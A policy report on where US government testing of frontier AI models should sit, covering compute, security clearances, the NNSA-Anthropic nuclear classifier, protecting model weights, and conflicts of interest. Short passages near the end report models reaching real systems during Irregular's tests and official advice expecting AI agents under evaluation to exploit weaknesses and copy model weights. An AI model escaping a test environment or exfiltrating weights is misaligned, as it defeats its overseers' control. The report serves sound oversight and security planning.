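Laboratory staff have already told Congress that their experience with the biggest supercomputers made the Energy Department the right place to develop AI for science and national security (Taylor, 2023, *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*). Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of the lead organizers, conceded that the department was "probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation". Testing falls between development and regulation, and the argument from computing is weaker for testing than for research.

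A laboratory's computers add almost nothing to tests that run on a developer's servers. Those tests depend on whether the developer grants access, how early it does so, and which safeguards it removes. A developer can also let outsiders retrain a model or study its internal workings without giving them the weights. An office with a cloud account and good access to models could therefore do more useful work than a laboratory that has the El Capitan supercomputer but no access.

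If a test's questions about nuclear weapons are classified, testers can't send them to a company's ordinary servers. They would have to copy the model's weights onto a classified system, either at a laboratory or in a cloud built for secret work. Sixteen chips might be enough to run the model, and a few hundred would also cover retraining and interpretability work.

Such a cluster would probably have to be new. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, 128 to 512 chips would cost $6.4 million to $25.6 million and draw about 1 MW at most. A laboratory would mainly contribute a guarded building, spare power and people who know how to run classified machines. It would not need to lend any supercomputer time. The Federation warns that CAISI+ could not safely hold developers' weights without a cluster secure enough to prevent theft.

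Some laboratories already test AI on a modest scale. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform designed at Livermore where electricity companies and others can upload a model, attack it and measure how easily it leaks data. The platform shows that a laboratory can build shared testing tools, though an electricity company's model is likely to be much smaller than a frontier model. Idaho National Laboratory's new Arco computer uses H200 chips, the type CAISI rents, and federal agencies can apply to use it, as The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility* (2026) reports. But the facility exists for nuclear energy research.

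### Who would get priority?

By default, AI testers would wait behind the laboratories' existing users. El Capitan's main job is to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, and few officials would interrupt that for a routine model evaluation. Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, which has started 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). AMD will use some of the other half for its own development and testing and offer some to new partners. Testers who bought time from AMD could come to depend on a company that sells chips to the developers they were testing.

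The choice of sponsor would affect the center's access to computers. The Energy Department could order its own laboratories to reserve chips for testing, and under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it would have a legal duty to test. A center sponsored by Commerce would have to negotiate as an outside customer. Argonne's proposed 100,000-GPU center might give it access, because the laboratory has asked how users could help pay for that center or reserve part of it. The Federation also suggests looking at a federal pilot program for an emergency reserve of computing power.

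Any agreement should guarantee a fixed number of chips within days of a developer offering a model for testing, and specify which other work would stop to free them. A promise of "access" to a supercomputer would be much less useful, since the testers' 30 days could run out while they waited in the queue.

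## Do security clearances and classified facilities favor a laboratory?

Security clearances and classified facilities favor a laboratory for testing the nuclear risks of frontier models. The national laboratories employ many of the people who know how nuclear weapons work, and already have rooms and computers approved for classified work. But most other tests of frontier models require little or no classified information, and the government has already used laboratory experts without moving its AI institute into a laboratory. A new center would have difficulty doing classified work, because recruits without clearances would wait most of a year to get them.

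### Why some tests are secret

Many of the right answers to questions about designing a nuclear weapon are secret. A tester who doesn't know them might believe a model's confident mistake or dismiss a correct answer that looks odd.

The results can be as sensitive as the questions. If the model gets 12 answers right, a weapon designer who saw a list of those 12 would know which of the model's claims to trust. The questions alone might show which steps the government considers difficult.

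Other subjects need less secrecy. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is in published papers, though governments keep some of it secret, such as findings from past weapons programs. A cyber test can use a simulated network, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. It needs secret information mainly when it draws on the government's hacking tools or on what the government knows about another country's tools. Tests of whether a model deceives its users or escapes their control don't need state secrets.

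One bill would use the national laboratories mainly to address nuclear-related risks, where their classified knowledge matters most. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Maloy and Jacobs, would have the laboratories test AI models for these risks and require the largest developers to cooperate.

### Clearances, rooms and networks

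The US government classifies secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, and a person's clearance sets the highest level they may see. Neither a clearance nor a senior job entitles anyone to access. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security*, an order on who may see its secrets, requires a "need-to-know" and a signed nondisclosure agreement as well as a clearance.

Nuclear secrets have their own category, Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this information is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has reviewed it. This complicates AI testing, because a model that worked out a real design detail from public sources might produce Restricted Data on an ordinary laptop. The Energy Department grants its own clearances, called Q and L, for this information. A tester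 with a Top Secret clearance from another agency would normally still need the department's approval to see weapon designs at one of its laboratories.

A contractor also needs a facility clearance, which covers the organization rather than a person. A company can't apply for one itself, as National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's managers, its owners and any foreign influence over it. An AI testing startup with foreign investors could find this difficult, while FFRDC operators such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon already do classified work.

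Classified work also requires approved facilities. Officials must approve a room before anyone discusses the most sensitive intelligence there, and they check such things as its walls, locks and alarms. They must also approve each computer network that holds classified information. Without an approved room, even an organization with excellent staff could not run a classified test.

### How long a clearance takes

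Defense Department contractors wait 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances. The Top Secret process takes 20 days for paperwork, 97 for the background investigation and 126 for adjudication, when officials decide whether to grant the clearance. Hiring more investigators would therefore shorten only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait.

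Older clearance times look shorter partly because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance Q1 2026 update* (2026) reports contractor times with that exclusion, and the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* does the same for the whole executive branch. ClearanceJobs has also published the Energy Department's times for fiscal 2024.

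| Applicants | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors, latest figures | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Defense contractors, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole executive branch, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 days | 92 days |
| Energy Department, fiscal 2024 | Fastest 90% | 144–174 days | 82–98 days |

The Energy Department's clearance times are the shortest, which may favor a laboratory slightly, but they are also the oldest figures. All the Top Secret times exceed the government's goal of 114 days, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites from a February 2026 GAO report. The backlog has grown from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26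 Q3)*.

If a Top Secret clearance took 243 days, a researcher who joined a new center in January could start Top Secret work in September. If the center needed six to 12 months from contract to first useful test, its first classified tests would come late in that range or after it. The center would also need staff who already had clearances when a developer offered a model for 30 days.

Agencies have ways to shorten the wait. The council estimates, using data from only about half of agencies, that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check. They may not have access to classified information at that point, but a new researcher could spend the first months on unclassified tests. Agencies can also grant temporary access to classified information while an investigation continues.

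It is quickest to use people who already have clearances. The council reports that moving a cleared worker to a new organization within the Defense Department takes about two days. It has no comparable figure for moves between departments. Still, the difference between 243 days and two is a strong reason to give urgent classified tests to an existing laboratory or defense FFRDC instead of a new center.

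### The nuclear tests of Claude

In the best-documented example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024. Its experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company drew on its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, so the laboratories' supercomputers were probably not essential.

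After a year of tests, the NNSA, the national laboratories and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it without giving the company secrets or giving the government users' conversations:

1. NNSA experts wrote a list of warning signs, using what they had learned from testing Claude. They kept the list at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic.
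2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

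The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that the test had few harmless prompts. The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts. Weapons queries must therefore have been about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2), leaving roughly 80 harmless prompts if the test had just over 300 prompts in total. A classifier that got all 80 right could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

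Even a low false-alarm rate would matter in ordinary use, because very few users ask about building nuclear weapons. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real weapons query and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 real queries and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for real conversations.

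The project is a good argument for involving the laboratories, since Anthropic could not have written the list of warning signs or checked the labels with the same authority. It is a weaker argument for moving CAISI into a laboratory, because the NNSA supplied its experts' knowledge through a partnership, which produced a tool that a private company could run without access to secrets. Anthropic also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

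### TRAINS and the May 2026 agreements

CAISI can also get this kind of help through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department and its laboratories, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health among the first members. Each was to lend experts and equipment for new tests and joint attempts to defeat models' safeguards. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

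CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow classified tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as building on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. Evaluators from other agencies give CAISI feedback through TRAINS.

It's unclear how much classified testing has followed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. It also didn't say how many of CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations used classified information.

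Neither CAISI nor the companies appear to have announced an end to the agreements, but Chris Fall, who directed CAISI when it signed them, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the office. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the office had recently been asked to report informally to part of the White House. The agreements could continue under this arrangement, but developers and other agencies might be less sure whom they were dealing with.

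### Who already has what

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | Weapons experts, classified computers and Energy Department clearances | Little advantage in tests that need no secrets |
| Defense FFRDCs | Cleared cyber experts who already work with defense agencies | A cap on staff time, and less knowledge of nuclear weapon design |
| CAISI with other agencies | Agreements with developers, and a choice of experts for each subject | Few staff, and partners that may have other priorities |
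| UK AISI with British security bodies | A large technical staff inside government | Dependence on US companies for most frontier models |

Whether a laboratory or a defense FFRDC is the better choice depends on the test. Los Alamos or Livermore would have a clear advantage for a nuclear test, but Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be at least as suitable as Los Alamos for a classified cyber test. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the defense centers in Liu's plan already work with the agencies responsible for the new cyber benchmarks.

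UK AISI has combined public research with security work without moving into a laboratory. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research body. The British government could therefore build up an AI institute and bring in classified knowledge when a test required it.

But clearances don't guarantee access to a foreign company's model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that a US official said the government wanted to make sure American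 systems were secure before allies received the models. If the US treats its testing more as a national security matter, sharing the work with Britain may become harder.

### What secrecy costs

Clearances would bring back the citizenship limits that an FFRDC could otherwise relax. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, asks people who need a clearance to prove their US citizenship. Some eligible researchers would also dislike questions about their finances, drug use and foreign contacts, or work they could never discuss at a conference. A center could lose fewer researchers by requiring clearances only for staff who run secret tests. If every employee needed one, the center would lose many of the people it hoped to attract with higher pay.

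Classification also makes it harder for developers to fix what testers find. An engineer without a clearance might learn that a model failed a nuclear-risk test but not which answers were dangerous. The NNSA's shareable list of warning signs avoided this problem, but cleared experts needed time to decide what they could safely reveal. Budgets for future tests should include that time.

Outsiders can't check a secret result. If the result were published, researchers elsewhere would usually have a chance to notice ordinary testing mistakes, such as a bad answer key or the wrong model settings. A second cleared team, preferably at a different laboratory, could repeat some of the tests. That would help with technical errors, but it would not tell the public whether officials had ignored the results.

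Secrecy can extend to the testing standards, as it has with the White House's framework for testing AI models. The administration finished the framework by early August 2026 but had still not published it in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", which is hard to assess without the standards. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework and sued. It received 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

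There are good reasons to hide nuclear answers and some cyber tests. Those reasons don't justify hiding the names of the tested companies, the rules for choosing models or what officials do with a bad result. A laboratory that is used to classified work might keep that information secret out of habit, although in this case the secrecy came from the White House.

A tester focused on national security might also neglect risks that can be studied without classified information. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, pointed out that there is still no standard way to test whether an AI agent behaves safely while booking a flight, since it can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Researchers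 could study that problem in public without clearances, so far more people could help.

### Borrowing the experts

CAISI could borrow cleared experts either by bringing them into its own office for a year or two or by sending a test to the laboratory where they already work.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, some nonprofits and FFRDCs, so a Los Alamos physicist could join CAISI temporarily. CAISI's staff could also work temporarily at the Department of Energy, whose *HQFMSP Chapter 3 April 2020* (2020) sets out how employees on loan from other agencies apply for clearances. The department treats people who come under the personnel act much like contractors, but also requires them to take a drug test.

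For AI evaluations that cover nuclear topics, CAISI would usually do better to send the work to the laboratory than to borrow a physicist, who would leave behind the approved computers and the colleagues who could check a difficult answer. CAISI could arrange access with the developer, agree on the test with the laboratory, and receive a classified report plus a shorter version for the developer. It would need at least a few cleared employees to judge the report.

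This arrangement depends on the laboratory making time for it. CAISI chairs TRAINS but can't order another agency's experts to drop their other work when a new model arrives, and a voluntary taskforce is a poor substitute for reserved staff. Paying for half the time of ten laboratory experts would cost CAISI about $2.4 million a year, at the $477,000 per staff year implied by the ceilings on defense FFRDCs. That is nearly a quarter of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, but it would be far cheaper than moving the institute.

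## How would developers' model weights and data be protected?

A developer's model weights are safest on the developer's own computers, and most tests can be run with the weights kept there. A testing center would still hold valuable secrets, such as methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Civil servants who reveal such secrets face a federal criminal penalty that mostly doesn't apply to contractors' staff, so an FFRDC would depend more on its contracts to keep them secret. Hackers have broken into both FFRDCs and government agencies.

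### What a tester might hold

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current outside evaluations use black-box access. Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internal calculations or retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and change all of those calculations.

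| What the tester holds | What a thief could do with it | Could the developer limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| An account for a version without safeguards | Get help with a cyberattack, for example | Yes, by closing the account |
| Successful jailbreaks and test logs | Get past the released model's safeguards | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses |
| Reasoning logs | Train a rival model to imitate them | No |
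| The probabilities behind each word | Work out the model's size and some of its design | No |
| Training details | Copy methods that took years to develop | No |
| Weights | Run the model indefinitely with no safeguards or monitoring | No |

Someone who stole a model's weights would avoid most of the cost of building it. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

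RAND counts one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online about a week later. In 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a Mistral model. In both cases the developer had given outsiders a copy, as developers would have to do with a test center.

Training methods could be worth as much as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of progress could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need. Someone could reveal some of these methods in a short conversation, whereas stealing weights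 requires moving a very large file.

A center often would not need the full details. For example, it could ask which dangerous subjects a developer had removed from the training data rather than inspect the data itself.

### Testing without a copy

Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let testers work through a special interface, an arrangement that *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers temporary accounts that close automatically, limiting each tester's access to what the job requires, and logging everything they do. The main drawback is that the center's test questions would pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could read them.

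Testers could also work at the developer's offices, on its machines, and read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Little confidential information would then leave the developer's offices. But the testers would depend on the developer for tools and technical help, and they could not work on classified questions in an ordinary office.

Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's weights and the center's test questions. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that hides data even from the computer's administrator while the chip works on it. The developer would load the weights, the center would load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The experts RAND interviewed strongly agreed that this technology was an important next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in 2024 that it was not ready for everyday use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves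 still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A center might first try enclaves on biology questions that are sensitive but not classified.

Security arrangements also take time, and testers rarely have much. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about what the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order would provide. Spending two of those weeks negotiating access would use up nearly half the testing time, so the center and the developer should agree on terms before a model is ready to test.

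### What the law protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Violators can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. The act generally doesn't cover contractors' staff. For example, it would cover a Los Alamos physicist who tested a model while on loan to CAISI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not one who tested it at Los Alamos as a lab employee. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a rival is a more serious federal crime for anyone, including contractors' staff, but that law doesn't cover careless disclosure.

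Contracts can fill some of this gap. Under the codified FAR, a contractor that needs other companies' proprietary data for certain government work must sign agreements with those companies to protect the data and use it only for that work. A developer could also ask each tester to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the sponsor could require the operator to discipline anyone who broke it.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from a company. Model weights would almost certainly qualify for this exemption. It is less clear whether CAISI's own findings about a model would, because CAISI produced them, although other exemptions might apply. The act usually doesn't cover files that stay at an FFRDC, but it does cover reports the FFRDC sends to its sponsoring agency.

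A cooperative research and development agreement, the kind that security vendors sign with NIST, would give developers more protection. The law bars the government from disclosing trade secrets that a company supplies under the agreement. It also lets the government withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been business secrets had the company produced them. CAISI's partnership with Scale AI is a collaborative research agreement, according to FedScoop.

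A contractor that runs a government-owned laboratory can sign these agreements with its agency's approval. An FFRDC in a university's own building might need its sponsor to sign instead. Either way, a center that wanted to publish its results would have to negotiate that right in advance.

The executive order says that developers' models should have "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats. But it also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. On the day the order was signed, the law firm WilmerHale told developers in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) to expect further discussion of how the government would handle trade secrets and weights. The administration's testing framework may have settled this, but it hasn't been published.

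### Who would pay for a leak?

If CAISI broke a confidentiality agreement, the developer could seek damages from the government. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), a federal court held that the Air Force had broken a cooperative research agreement by disclosing a company's proprietary data. Damages for a theft by hackers would be harder to win. The government is generally immune from negligence suits over decisions that involve policy judgment, which might include how much to spend on security.

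The government is also not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so a developer would have to sue an FFRDC's operator. The operator has less immunity than the government, but a university or nonprofit could struggle to pay for the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. At the national laboratories, the Energy Department generally reimburses operators for such claims unless their managers acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct, so taxpayers might pay in the end.

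Compensation for data stolen from the government can be slow and small. In 2015, OPM, the federal personnel office, disclosed the theft of background-check files on about 21.5 million people. An appeals court let the victims sue both OPM and a contractor whose login the hackers had used, but not until 2019. The case settled in 2022 for $63 million, or about $3 for each person affected. An AI company could not use the privacy law behind the claim against OPM, because that law protects only individuals.

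The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make the gaps in the law more serious because developers would have to hand over their weights. It sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing but has no provisions on confidentiality, secure storage or liability. The Trade Secrets Act would cover the department's employees but not the laboratory staff who would probably run the tests. The bill also calls for outside assessments where feasible, which could give more people copies of the weights.

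KDXU reports that the ATOMIC Act would require developers to provide "secure access" and technical information for nuclear tests, and would protect their trade secrets. Depending on the details, a developer might be able to provide that access without handing over its model weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sets out five levels of security for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI.

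| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | A small number of monitored copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
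| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2026, a group working with AI companies and government partners published a draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft builds on NIST's main catalog of security controls, which federal agencies already use, but says some of its own requirements depart significantly from current practice.

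A test center would have one advantage over a developer in reaching the higher levels, because it could run its copy of the model on an isolated network, while the developer has to keep the model online for customers. RAND's SL5 also requires protection equivalent to that given to highly sensitive intelligence, and some national laboratories already protect other secrets that well.

Giving a center a copy of a model's weights could only add to the risk of theft. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo good protection elsewhere. If a developer had reached RAND's security level 3, giving the weights to a center at level 2 would be a mistake, however good the center's researchers were.

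The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought developers would have to cut the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens, to secure the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Liu's plan for the defense centers would need 12 to 16 people working on one model to finish a test in 30 days. Most could use an interface that kept them from copying the weights.

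### The MITRE breach

In early January 2024, Chinese state hackers broke into a MITRE research network called NERVE. They used two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product, and got around its multifactor login. They then moved through the systems that ran the network's virtual computers. MITRE did not discover them until April, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hacked by State-Sponsored Group via Ivanti Zero-Days*.

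NERVE was an unclassified network for research and prototypes. MITRE took it offline, notified the authorities and affected parties, and said it had found no sign that the hackers had reached its main network or its partners' systems (MITRE, 2024). MITRE later said in a closing statement that it had finished its investigation, with help from law enforcement and the security company CrowdStrike, and had published technical accounts of the attack.

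MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said the company had taken every step that Ivanti and the government recommended, but that these were "clearly not enough". He said more than 1,700 organizations had suffered the same kind of attack. His recommendations included zero-trust networks, and MITRE was helping NIST write a guide to them at the time.

Hackers went unnoticed at MITRE for three months, which could be long enough to steal a large model unless the rate at which data can leave is limited, as RAND proposes. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 has about 1.6 terabytes of weights, so hackers who took one megabyte a second unnoticed would have the whole model in 19 days. A test that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs to send out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If hardware enforced that limit, the hackers would get about a fifth of the weights in 90 days. They could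 get more by compressing the weights first, and RAND's experts disagreed about how well such limits would work in practice.

### Would a government institute be safer?

Hackers also used Ivanti flaws in January 2024 to break into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises others on such attacks. They reached a system where chemical companies had filed security plans for their plants. The agency found no evidence of data theft, but it had to warn the companies that the hackers might have taken their data. An AI developer would be in much the same position if hackers broke into CAISI.

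The national laboratories and the Energy Department have had breaches too. In 2023, hackers stole personal data on more than 45,000 people from Idaho National Laboratory's personnel system, which an outside company hosted. In 2025, other hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Energy Department said that the attack affected only a few systems and that it knew of no loss of classified information.

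As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these breaches reached an isolated classified network, so they are weak evidence of how safe weights would be on one. But secrecy and isolation don't guarantee safety. RAND cites the loss of secret hacking tools from both the NSA and the CIA.

The record therefore doesn't show that either contractors or civil servants are more secure. Security depends much more on which network holds the weights and how many people and programs can reach it.

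### One test site or several?

A single center could afford better guards and security engineers than several small ones, but it would also give foreign spies a strong reason to concentrate on one place. Suppose five sites each hold one developer's model, and each site has a 2% chance of having its model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen that year is about 10%. If one site with the same 2% risk held all five, the chance of a theft would be only 2%, but thieves could take all five models at once. The average loss would be 0.1 models a year either way, so the single site would be safer only if its better security outweighed the extra attacks it attracted.

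That seems plausible for a classified laboratory that already defends itself against foreign intelligence services, but less so for a new center in its first year. Testing on developers' own servers avoids the problem, since it creates no extra copies of the weights.

A center that needed the weights could reduce the danger by deleting them after each test. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year and 30 days for each, it would hold only one to three models at a time. Deletion would help less against hackers who stayed for three months, as they did at MITRE, because they would be there for some part of five to ten evaluations. It would also make a disputed test harder to repeat, so the developer should have to keep the exact version that the center tested.

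When one organization tests models for many developers, its mistakes can also affect many of them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during tests set up by Irregular, a private testing company. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to a fault in a single test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The article argues that a tester should be able to tell a customer months later whether its tests used a faulty setup. An FFRDC's sponsor could require this in its task orders, and could also require the center to tell every affected developer.

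A model being tested could also steal weights or data itself. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advice on incidents during AI training and evaluation. The agencies tell organizations to expect AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and they name the copying of model weights as a particular concern, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They recommend machines that testers use only once and a strict list of permitted network connections. A center would need both even if it fully trusted the model's developer.

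## Could the center be neutral toward the companies it tests?

An FFRDC would probably be more neutral than a company that sells services to AI developers, but less neutral than its supporters suggest. Developers don't pay FFRDCs to test their models, but they do supply the national laboratories with models, engineers and joint projects, so a laboratory may want a model to pass. CAISI seems to have fewer such ties, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

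### Three kinds of conflict

The FAR's conflict-of-interest rules, in *Subpart 9.5* (2026), are meant to prevent biased judgment and unfair competition, and they apply to nonprofits as well as companies. In January 2025 the FAR Council proposed new rules that divide conflicts into three kinds.

Unequal access to information arises when a contractor learns something through government work that helps it win another contract. For example, a center's staff might discover how to get past the safeguards of several unreleased models. If another division of the center's operator then bid to protect an agency's AI systems, it might know about weaknesses that rival bidders did not.

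"Biased ground rules" arise when a contractor influences the requirements for a contract and then competes for it. For example, an AI center might write the test that a model must pass before agencies can buy it, while the center's parent organization sells software for running that test. Current rules normally bar a contractor that writes the complete specifications for an existing product from supplying that product until at least the end of the initial production contract.

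Impaired objectivity means a contractor's interests could bias its judgment, for example when it reviews its own work or a partner's. If the government experts who helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier later tested Claude's nuclear safeguards, they would partly be evaluating their own work.

For AI testing, impaired objectivity is the most serious of these conflicts, because a biased test could lead the government to overlook a dangerous model. Unfair competition mainly hurts other bidders. Yet the FAR Council's proposal is more lenient about bias than about unfair competition. A contracting officer could accept some risk of biased judgment if it was manageable and the benefits of hiring the contractor outweighed it. Accepting an unfair competitive advantage would instead require a waiver from a senior official. That makes sense for ordinary purchasing, but the sponsor of an AI center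 should be stricter about bias.

### The rules for contractors and FFRDCs

The consultancy McKinsey worked for opioid makers and the Food and Drug Administration in the same years. After an outcry, Congress ordered new conflict-of-interest rules in December 2022, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

The law gave the FAR Council until June 2024 to finish the rule. In July 2026, four senators from both parties wrote to the White House procurement office to complain that it was still unfinished (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). The council had rewritten the FAR's ethics rules in the meantime, but Schwabe notes that it left the 2025 proposal to be handled in a separate rulemaking.

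Under the existing rules, a contracting officer must look for conflicts of interest early and deal with any significant ones before awarding the contract. An agency head can waive the rules in writing. In an example from *Subpart 9.5* that is close to AI testing, a contractor helps a regulator process license applications, and the government should bar it from advising any of the applicants during that work and for a reasonable time afterwards. Frontier models don't need licenses, but Commerce could put the same restriction in a testing contract.

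FFRDCs have stricter duties than ordinary contractors, which can often keep a conflict of interest if they manage it well. An FFRDC must be free of organizational conflicts, and *FAR Overhaul* makes no exception for manageable ones. Before renewing a center's agreement, the sponsor must also assess whether the center has stayed objective and independent. The center has a duty to disclose only to the sponsor, not to the public or the companies it tests.

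The center's neutrality would depend a lot on what its sponsor counts as a conflict of interest. The 2025 proposal would help by counting the interests of a contractor's affiliates, since an FFRDC's parent organization can still bid for other federal contracts.

The FAR requires some contractor employees to sign nondisclosure agreements and forbids them to use inside information for personal gain. But these rules are for people who help agencies buy things, so they might not cover someone who tests a model. The sponsor would have to add similar terms to the center's contract.

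### Do FFRDCs have a stake in the result?

Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists memo that the defense centers "hold no stake" in the result because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, which Liu thinks keeps them from depending on developers' money.

The FAR doesn't guarantee that the center would be neutral. Each sponsor decides whether its center may take outside work, and the FAR's definition of an outside funder includes organizations outside the government. A sponsor that wanted to bar developers' money would have to do so in the agreement.

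A center can also have a stake in a company's success without receiving its money. The best-documented examples are at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

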